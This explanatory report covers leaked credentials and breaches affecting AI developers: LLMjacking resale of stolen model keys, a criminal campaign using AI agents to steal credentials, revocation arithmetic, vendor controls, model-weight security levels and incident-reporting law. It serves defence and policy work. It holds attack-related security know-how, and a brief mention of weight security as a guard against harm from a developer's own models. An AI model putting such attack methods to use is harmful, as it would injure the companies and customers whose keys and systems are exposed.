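Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) draws on much broader data. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, combined records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and incident-response firms. The records cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. They date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so they cover the period of the Drift thefts but none of the 2026 incidents.

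Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches. The share was 30% in the previous edition, double the 15% of the year before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). Changes in who contributes data could explain some of this rise, but a tripling in two years is hard to explain that way alone.

The 48% covers third-party breaches, which can include breaches that did not grow out of an earlier one. According to the blog jcmunera.pages.dev (2026), one of Verizon's three types of third-party breach is an attack through a product the victim uses. A company can therefore count if an intruder gets in through an unpatched flaw in software it bought, even if nobody ever broke into the software's maker.

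In Verizon's data, stolen credentials were the first way in for 13% of breaches, compared with 31% for exploited software flaws, in a sample of 19,905 that excludes staff errors and misuse. Credentials had ranked first in the previous edition. They look less important here than in the cases so far, but the ranking covers only the first step of a breach. If an intruder exploited a flaw to enter a server, then used a key copied from it to reach a database, the breach would count under flaws, even though the damage came from using the key.

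Verizon also measured how quickly outside suppliers fix weaknesses in their cloud accounts. The suppliers resolved half of the problems with missing or badly configured two-factor login within a month, but took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions.

### How soon attackers use what they find

Attackers try leaked credentials within minutes or hours. In 2025 Entro Security, which sells tools for managing the credentials that programs use, deliberately exposed working Amazon cloud keys and recorded every attempt to use them (*LLMjacking in the Wild*). GBHackers (2025) reported that the first attempt came after 17 minutes on average and nine minutes at the fastest. Some attackers checked which AI models they could run with the keys.

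Because Entro planted the keys, it knew exactly when each exposure began, which victims of real breaches rarely know. But it put them on sites such as GitHub and Pastebin, which bots search constantly. Someone may take much longer to find a key in a stolen private file. That took less than three days at Grafana Labs and almost four weeks at Cloudflare.

It seems odd that most of the 2022 keys still work if bots find public keys within minutes. One likely reason is that owners revoke a key when they notice a large bill, so the keys that last for years are mainly those that nobody wanted or that someone is using quietly.

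AI agents may also shorten the wait for private material. In September 2026, Google's threat researchers described a financially motivated group that used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expects criminals to favour attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". A security team that waited until the next morning to discuss such a campaign would be too late to prevent the theft.

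A larger campaign ran from 9 to 19 November. CloudSEK's *React2Keys* reports that attackers stole more than 50,000 credentials, including keys for AI services, cloud accounts and payment systems, from over 19,000 victims. They exploited a flaw in React, a widely used set of tools for building websites, on unpatched servers. *AI-Powered React2Keys Campaign Stole 50,000 Credentials From 400 Organizations* (Faisal, 2026) reports that CloudSEK got into the attackers' systems and recovered a log of 1.9 million lines. The log is better evidence than an attacker's claims, but CloudSEK sells threat intelligence and has published the only analysis.

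The 19,000 figure in *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) counts servers, while CloudSEK links the campaign to just over 400 organisations. One organisation can run many servers, and many servers can't be traced to an owner.

According to Arghire's *React2Keys Campaign Steals 50,000 Credentials via React2Shell Exploitation* (2026), the attackers checked which credentials worked and stockpiled the valuable ones. They also used stolen resources for further attacks, and Fadilpašić reports that the victims paid for most of the campaign. IntelFusions' *Next.js hackers steal AI and cloud keys from exposed servers* (2026) reports CloudSEK's warning that installing the fix won't undo the damage, since the stolen keys still work.

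AI seems to have added speed more than scale. By the Australian police's count, TeamPCP's malware took roughly ten times as many credentials. Large thefts don't require a team of agents, but agents can quickly do the tedious work of sorting and testing the stolen credentials.

### LLMjacking as a business

A stolen key for an AI provider is easy to turn into money because other people want cheap access to the models. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on incidents that its subsidiary Mandiant investigated at companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in some cases the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. One attacker sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of more than 17 a second.

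Sellers bundle stolen keys into gateways that route customers' requests to whichever account is available. One such service charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and cost a single victim almost $1 million. The seller pays nothing for the models, so almost any price is profitable. Revoking a key stops that victim's losses but does little harm to the business, because the seller can switch customers to another key. Thieves stockpile keys partly for this reason.

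In several incidents, the victim had never turned on AI services in its cloud account, and the attacker turned them on. So a company that uses no AI models can still become a victim of LLMjacking if someone steals its cloud credentials. Mandiant's figures come from incidents serious enough for companies to hire it to respond, so they describe severe incidents rather than typical ones.

Even an organisation that studies AI closely can overlook a stolen key. METR, which tests the abilities of advanced models, had an API key stolen in March 2026. The thieves used $600,000 worth of credits, and nobody noticed for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). METR wasn't paying for the credits, so it avoided the cost but may also have missed the usual warning of an unexpectedly large bill.

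### WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev

Three companies that supply services to software developers disclosed breaches within a short period in autumn 2026: WorkOS, which provides login systems; Northflank, which hosts applications; and Trigger.dev, which runs automated jobs. In *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, Arghire (2026) describes the breaches as part of a wave of attacks in which hackers steal AI access tokens for LLMjacking and use AI tools to work faster.

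There is no public evidence that any of the three incidents began with credentials leaked earlier, but it can't be ruled out. As of 1 November, Northflank had not explained how the attackers got in, and the question is also open for WorkOS and Trigger.dev.

Leaked credentials can be misused even when a company responds to a breach quickly. According to Northflank's timeline, given in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), Wiz alerted the company at 11:43 UTC, an engineer was looking at the alert one minute later, and the first fix came at 12:02. On 30 October, Northflank told customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted all their stored settings, and said customers had already reported unauthorised use of their AI keys. Although Northflank could repair its own network in minutes, its customers had to cancel each key with the provider that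 had issued it.

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, discovered an attack on 6 October in which criminals stole secrets and billing information. On 24 October, intruders reached its development machines through a cloud provider that had been attacked the day before, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks has announced no link between the two breaches, and the known route into the second was through the provider. The first breach therefore shouldn't be assumed to have led to the second, although the theft of secrets followed by another intrusion resembles the LastPass sequence.

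### Revocation against first use

The damage from a leaked credential depends on two intervals, both of which start at the moment of exposure. One ends when somebody first misuses the credential and the other when the owner revokes it. If revocation comes first, the leak does no harm through that credential. If misuse comes first, the cost depends on what the credential opens:

| Stolen credential | What one use can do | What later revocation saves |
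|---|---|---|
| Key for an AI provider | Run models at the owner's expense | All further charges |
| Token for reading code or records | Copy everything it can open | Anything not yet copied |
| Token for publishing software | Send malware to every user who updates | Users who have not yet updated |

If a thief starts using an AI key 17 minutes after it leaks and runs up charges of $100,000 a day, the owner loses about $3,000 by revoking it an hour after the leak and almost $700,000 by waiting a week. Even late revocation is well worthwhile, because it stops further charges. With a token for reading code, however, the thief may finish copying within the first hour, and revoking the token a week later would then recover nothing.

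The time an owner takes to revoke a leaked credential includes the time before anyone notices the leak, which is often the longest part. METR took weeks to notice, and CrowdSec removed its former employee's access without knowing that someone had already used it. A company that can replace every key within an hour of an alert gains little if the alert comes a month late. Credentials that expire automatically avoid this delay because they stop working even if nobody notices the leak.

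### What the evidence leaves out

Investigators usually link a compromise to an earlier breach by starting from the damage and working backwards. If a company leaks a key, revokes it within an hour and suffers no damage, there is no second incident to investigate, and the company often has no reason to make the leak public. Verizon's definition of a breach also excludes such cases, because it requires confirmed disclosure of data, not just exposure.

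Investigators can't tell how likely a leak is to lead to a breach just by tracing breaches to earlier leaks, because they also need to know how many companies had leaked credentials. For example, 50 breaches traced to leaks would mean a 5% chance if 1,000 companies had leaked credentials, but a 50% chance if only 100 had.

A statistic about victims alone has the same problem. If 75% of breached companies had an earlier infection with credential-stealing malware, but 70% of similar companies that suffered no breach had one too, knowing about an infection would hardly help anyone predict the next breach.

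Some cases where one breach led to another are also missing from the record, because many companies never establish how an intruder got in. Missing cases where a company recovered without a second breach are probably more numerous, given how many credentials leak each year, but nobody has counted either kind.

No study yet gives the probability that one breach leads to another. To estimate it, researchers would have to start with a group of exposed organisations and a similar group that was not exposed, then track later breaches in both. The March attack on Trivy comes close to providing both groups, because chance largely decided which projects ran its add-on while it was malicious. Comparing later breaches in the two groups would give a fair estimate if enough projects were willing to report what happened.

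## What developers can do after an incident

Nobody can yet say how likely a breached developer is to be breached again, but the developer can work out what the intruder may have taken and make it useless. The method depends on whether the intruder obtained a credential, knowledge of the developer's systems, or control over a vendor's access.

### Finding every credential

A company can only revoke the credentials it knows about. Cloudflare did not revoke four because it believed they were unused, and CrowdSec checked its current developers' machines, but the stolen token had come from a former employee's laptop. It is safer to start with the systems worth protecting and list every credential they accept, along with who owns each credential, what it gives access to and when it was last used. Many cloud and code-hosting services can produce most of this list automatically.

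The list won't show where copies of credentials have ended up. In an incident dated 18 March 2026, six days before its first compromise, LiteLLM found that its gateway could write customers' API keys in plain text into usage logs and monitoring data if the customer had added a certain kind of filter for checking requests. Administrators could read the keys in the logs, and anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them in the monitoring data. LiteLLM gives the duration of the exposure as unknown. Nobody had chosen to store keys in those places, so an ordinary inventory would not have included them. So after a breach, a company also has to search for credentials in everything the intruder could read, as Cloudflare did with its stolen support cases.

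### Revoking before the investigation ends

Investigators sometimes prefer to watch an intruder before cutting off access, because an intruder who loses one credential may switch to another that nobody has found. That can make sense for a government tracking a spy, but it is too risky for most stolen credentials, because attackers try exposed keys within minutes or hours and can do serious damage with a single use of a publishing token. LastPass's decision to leave its encrypted storage key in place shows the danger of deciding whether an intruder can use a stolen credential before replacing it.

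However, revoking a credential can destroy evidence. By the time CrowdSec investigated, its stolen token no longer existed, and the company had to ask GitHub to trace the token's history. Staff can avoid this problem by taking a few minutes, before they revoke a credential, to save the relevant logs and the record of who owned it, what it could access and when it was used.

Changing credentials can alert an intruder, but atomic rotation replaces them all at once, so the intruder has none left to switch to. The main objection is that it causes outages. Some services reduce the disruption by accepting both old and new credentials for a while, but during that time an intruder may be able to use an old credential to read its replacement, as the attackers may have done at Aqua.

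A company can get most of the benefit without stopping everything. The dangerous credentials are those that give access to other credentials, such as the ones for the secret store, the build pipeline and the login system. If staff revoke all of these together and accept the outage, they can replace the rest gradually, because no old credential can then read the replacements. This fails if the intruder still controls an engineer's computer, which is how the LastPass intruder got newly rotated keys, so someone has to check the devices of the people doing the work before they start.

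Practice replacing credentials also makes the resulting outages shorter. After an outage, Microsoft stopped rotating its signing keys, which left it with an old key and no recent experience of replacing one. A company that automatically replaces its credentials every month finds out which programs this breaks before it has an intruder to deal with.

### Checking that the old credential fails

As LiteLLM's unrevoked master key showed, someone has to try each old credential and record that the system refused it. Other systems may still accept a secret that the live system refuses. Some systems also check only a token's signature and expiry date, not whether it has been cancelled. A cancelled token can keep working on those systems until it expires, so the tester has to retry it until it fails and then search the logs for the period in between. The tester should preferably be someone other than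 the person who rotated the credentials. The organisation that told Kevin Beaumont it had rotated all its credentials found out it was wrong only because an outsider tried them.

### The chance of missing one in 5,000

Cloudflare replaced more than 5,000 production credentials after its 2023 breach. Suppose a developer has exactly 5,000 and its staff miss each one with a probability of 0.1%, independently of the others. That rate seems realistic, since Cloudflare had earlier missed four out of thousands. The chance of catching any particular credential is 0.999, so the chance of catching all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 5,000 times, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one survives is therefore

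1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3%

On average, five survive. To have a 95% chance of missing none, the staff would need an error rate *p* that satisfies (1 − *p*)^5000 = 0.95, which is about one mistake in 97,500. They would have to be almost a hundred times more accurate than in the first case, during an emergency.

Real mistakes are not independent. Cloudflare missed all four credentials for the same reason, a belief that they were unused. A company can also miss many credentials at once by forgetting the system they belong to. Suppose the 5,000 credentials are split evenly among 100 systems, and staff have a 0.1% chance of overlooking each system. They still miss five credentials on average, but the chance of missing any falls to 9.5%, and if they miss any, they miss at least 50.

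| What staff can overlook | Chance of at least one miss | Credentials that survive when there is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 5,000 credentials separately | 99.3% | About 5 |
| Each of 100 systems with 50 credentials | 9.5% | 50 or more |
| Each of 10 powerful credentials, counting only those | 1.0% | Almost always 1 |

The independent model therefore probably overestimates the chance that any credential survives and underestimates how many survive when any do. It also assumes that all credentials are equally likely to survive, but old and poorly documented ones are the easiest to overlook. Developers often gave those credentials broad permissions years ago to get something working.

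The last row of the table shows why limiting what each credential can do matters more than rotating perfectly. If only ten of the 5,000 credentials can publish software, change security settings or reach model weights, a team with the same 0.1% error rate has a 99% chance of revoking all ten. Two people could check those ten by hand in an afternoon. The team will probably miss some of the other 4,990, but each of those would give an attacker very little access.

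### Making a surviving credential less useful

The Trivy attackers released a malicious scanner using a service account that had far more access than it needed. According to Aqua Security, the attackers also tried to use the account to plant credential-stealing jobs in other parts of the company's open-source code. Aqua has since tightened the permissions of its automation and reduced its use of long-lived tokens.

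*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, recommends a further step for administrators, called *just-in-time access*. An engineer who needs to repair a server first gives a reason, such as a ticket number, and then receives a credential that works only for that task and expires automatically after a set time. The system records how the credential was used. The credential is useless to an intruder who copies it a day later, but an intruder whose code is running on the engineer's machine during the repair can still use it, just as the TanStack attackers used short-lived tokens from inside the pipeline. Engineers also can't get credentials if the system that issues them is down, so companies usually keep an emergency account, which needs particularly close monitoring.

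A physical limit on data transfer can protect model weights even when every credential has failed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), proposes keeping weights in isolated enclaves with a hardware cap on how fast data can leave. If the weights fill one terabyte and the connection carries ten megabits a second, a thief with full access would need more than nine days to copy them. At one megabit a second, it would take three months. Nine days may not be long enough to catch the thief, since LiteLLM's October intruder went unnoticed for 11, but three months would give defenders many chances to notice. According to the draft, the cap might also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because those sites have to exchange large amounts of data.

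### Treating leaked knowledge as public

A company can't revoke information that an intruder has read, but it can go through the leaked files and work out how an attacker could use each one. It can reduce some of these risks quickly. CrowdSec can change its reporting thresholds at any time, and a company whose documents name the people with the most powerful keys can check those people's computers the same day. A network layout is much harder to change, so a company is usually better off assuming that attackers know the layout and strengthening the systems in it.

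In the invented example of the developer Halden and its contractor Brightmark, the stolen diagram shows where Halden's evaluation server is. Halden could move the server, but Brightmark's graders would need the new address, which could leak the same way. If the diagram also shows that the server accepts connections from any Brightmark machine, Halden should change that rule first.

Predictable names are a separate problem because outsiders can use them to guess the names of future systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest giving each compartment of sensitive research a codeword that doesn't describe its contents, and restricting access to the list that matches codewords to contents. A developer could name unreleased models this way too. Outsiders who had seen old names could not work out the next one, but new employees would find it harder to locate things, and attackers would have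 a reason to steal the list.

Since names and addresses leak anyway, the server that runs a model needs to check on every request whether the person making it may use that model. The RAND report groups its security measures into five levels by the strength of the attacker they are meant to stop. At the first level, against amateurs, internal test models must be behind strong login controls and impossible to find by searching or scanning. Those measures would not have been enough for Claude Mythos Preview, because the amateurs who reportedly reached it already had a contractor's login. The relevant measure appears only at the third level, where each compartment has a list of named people, and someone regularly checks the list against the permissions the systems actually enforce. RAND judges that most frontier developers could start on the third level now, so they have little reason to put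 off making such lists.

### Narrowing what vendors can reach

RAND treats vendors with access to information as a separate attack route. It cites the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which intruders used credentials stolen from a subcontractor. The vendors it lists include cloud hosts, consultants, chat and document services, and security tools that can read a company's code, as Trivy could.

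Suppose 40 Brightmark graders share one account, which never expires and opens Halden's whole evaluation system. Halden replaces it with 40 personal accounts. Each account opens only its grader's current project and stops working when that project ends. If a thief copies one grader's login in March and the project ends in April, the login won't work in June, even if nobody noticed the theft. If the thief uses it in March, Halden can see from the logs whose login it was and close that account without locking out the other 39 graders.

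Letting a contractor decide who gets an account saves a developer the work of managing accounts for thousands of temporary workers, but an intruder in the contractor's systems could then create new approved users. Halden can let Brightmark propose names but should keep the final list itself. It should also put unreleased models in a separate environment from the ones that most graders use, so that a forgotten permission in one doesn't give access to the other. The separation between Trivy and Aqua's commercial product seems to have worked this way.

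The SL5 draft is stricter about visitors to the most secure areas, where vendors must have an escort with the highest clearance level at all times and staff must log everything the vendors do. This would be practical for a technician repairing a cooling system, but hardly for thousands of people grading answers from home. With remote graders, the realistic protection is to keep anything valuable out of the environment they use.

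Mercor confirmed its breach about a week before the Mythos Preview launch but did not finish investigating until late June. A developer's contract could require a vendor to report a suspected breach within a day, before the vendor knows the details. The developer also needs a current list of what the vendor holds, so that it can treat everything on the list as leaked from the first day. A vendor can report a breach only after detecting it, however, and CrowdSec took almost four months to discover its own loss.

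Contracts also don't always cover the software that suppliers use. The SL5 draft would have developers pass their security requirements on to their suppliers' own suppliers, which would have covered a company that Mercor paid. But anyone can install LiteLLM or Trivy for free without signing anything, so there may be no contract to include the requirement. To protect against compromised open-source software, a developer has to rely on technical measures, such as fixing versions and waiting before installing new ones, and ask its vendors to do the same.

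**Dependence on a few contractors.** Strict terms are of limited use if the developer can't do without the contractor. The SL5 draft recommends using a range of suppliers where feasible, but each added supplier is another that could be breached. If every contractor has a 5% chance of a breach in a given year, a developer with one contractor has a 5% chance of losing everything it shared. If it splits the work equally among three, the chance of at least one breach rises to 14%, assuming breaches are independent, but each would expose only about a third of the material. The expected loss is the same. Splitting the work helps protect research plans, because a competitor learns less from a third of the orders, but it increases the risk to anything all three contractors need in full, such as login instructions.

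### Accepting slower releases

A second approval, a review of each dependency and a waiting period for new packages all slow development. Developers can face strong pressure to avoid these delays. LiteLLM, for example, relaxed its approval rule in October to publish more often, days before the malicious release.

Waiting before installing new versions can also protect customers from ordinary bugs. In July 2026, a bug in two LiteLLM versions doubled or tripled some teams' daily spending on Claude Code, and LiteLLM fixed it after six days. A customer who waited a week would have heard about the bug before installing an affected version. But waiting can also delay a fix that customers need. In September, one of LiteLLM's business customers had repeated outages caused by a defect that the developers had already fixed in a newer version. LiteLLM had finished the fix two days before it declared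 the customer's version stable, but did not add it to that version until 9 September. A company with a waiting period therefore needs a named person who can approve urgent fixes early.

Approval rules can also delay the response to an attack. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to consider this risk before they require two people to approve an action that may be needed immediately. In October, LiteLLM had to wake several people before it could withdraw its malicious images. Developers should require two people to publish software but allow one person on duty to take it down.

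### Publishing what happened

A public report helps the people whose credentials a breach exposed, but attackers read it too. Jensen and colleagues worry that AI agents can turn a published fix into an attack before users upgrade. A description of a weakness that the company has not yet fixed could be just as useful to attackers.

Developers can safely publish most of what users need immediately, because the attacker already knows which versions were malicious, when they were available and which credentials they could reach. Developers can wait to explain how the intruder moved through the company until someone has tested that the route is closed. LiteLLM followed roughly this order in October. It notified users on the day of the incident and published a full analysis two days later, after it had decided to revoke every token it owned. Aqua disclosed the first Trivy incident on 1 March, while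 the attackers still had working credentials. They may have learned from the disclosure that Aqua was rotating credentials, but they would probably have noticed as soon as one of their tokens stopped working.

Keeping quiet permanently also makes it harder for other companies to protect themselves. By September 2025, Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got from its code to its customers' tokens, so other vendors with a similar arrangement could not check whether they had the same weakness.

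### RAND's security levels and their successors

The best-known scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND. The report identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and defined five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. One co-author came from Irregular, the evaluation company whose misconfiguration later affected three developers' tests. Google DeepMind used the levels in the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended a level for each dangerous capability.

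Several later documents build on the scale. The July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extends it from weights to research knowledge and describes 44 attack routes. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that produced the draft standard, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort with the same goal. *AI Integrity* (2026) urges NIST to write voluntary security standards for frontier developers, covering tampering as well as theft.

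These levels rate a developer by the strongest attacker it could keep out. They are less reliable after a breach, because a weak attacker with a leaked credential can get through defences built to stop a strong one. A developer might pass an assessment at a high level while a contractor's old login or a key copied from a supplier still works.

None of these documents requires anyone to show that an earlier incident is closed. RAND describes its report as a way to judge what protection would require and warns against using it as a compliance checklist. The SL5 draft is a first instalment, limited to measures that take years to prepare, and it adds no controls for incident response. It builds on a NIST catalogue that already has a family of such controls and a control for agreements that require suppliers to report compromises. A later version could therefore cover closure and contractors with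 few new controls, though the current draft already covers contractors quite well.

### Anthropic's policy and its training delay

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports with outside review. No main section is devoted to contractors or past breaches, though a risk report could discuss either. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic was to document how its more dangerous models would meet its security standard when they ran in a partner's environment, which is close to the problem that Mythos Preview later exposed. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes the security of model weights among the measures for blocking harm from the company's own models.

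Anthropic made a much more visible sacrifice in November 2026, when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage that gives the main reasons as improving the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a separate pause in the general release of new models.

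The delay shows that a leading developer will slow down partly for security, but it is weaker evidence about how developers close incidents. Amodei says no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the delay, even though Cathedral had got into Anthropic's business software only the month before. Anthropic will also judge for itself whether its security has improved enough. Amodei's five proposed principles for legislation include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded in companies, any of which could in theory be used to check whether an old breach was closed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough, but its main objections concern alignment and an agreement with China.

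### Reporting duties in California and the EU

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As passed, it gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. On the public evidence, none of the breaches from Trivy to Cathedral would have qualified. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. These duties apply only to developers, so a contractor such as Mercor has none under this law. The law also doesn't require proof that an incident is closed.

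The state keeps these reports out of public records and is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. This avoids informing attackers, but the summaries will do little to help other developers work out which supplier to check.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed, adds deadlines. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve it, and deliver a final report within 60 days after that.

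This reporting requirement is closer to a duty to close an incident than anything in the California law, because the reports continue until the developer declares the incident resolved. But the developer makes that declaration itself, and LastPass and Aqua both announced that they had dealt with intruders who were still active. A regulator could ask for the evidence that was missing in those cases, such as a list of the exposed credentials and a record showing that each one is now rejected.

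Privacy law requires contractors to tell developers about some breaches. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for another company must notify that company of a breach without undue delay, and California's data breach law has a similar rule. Neither law covers a leaked marking scheme, server diagram or naming convention that contains no personal data, so a developer that wants to be told about those leaks has to require it in the contract.
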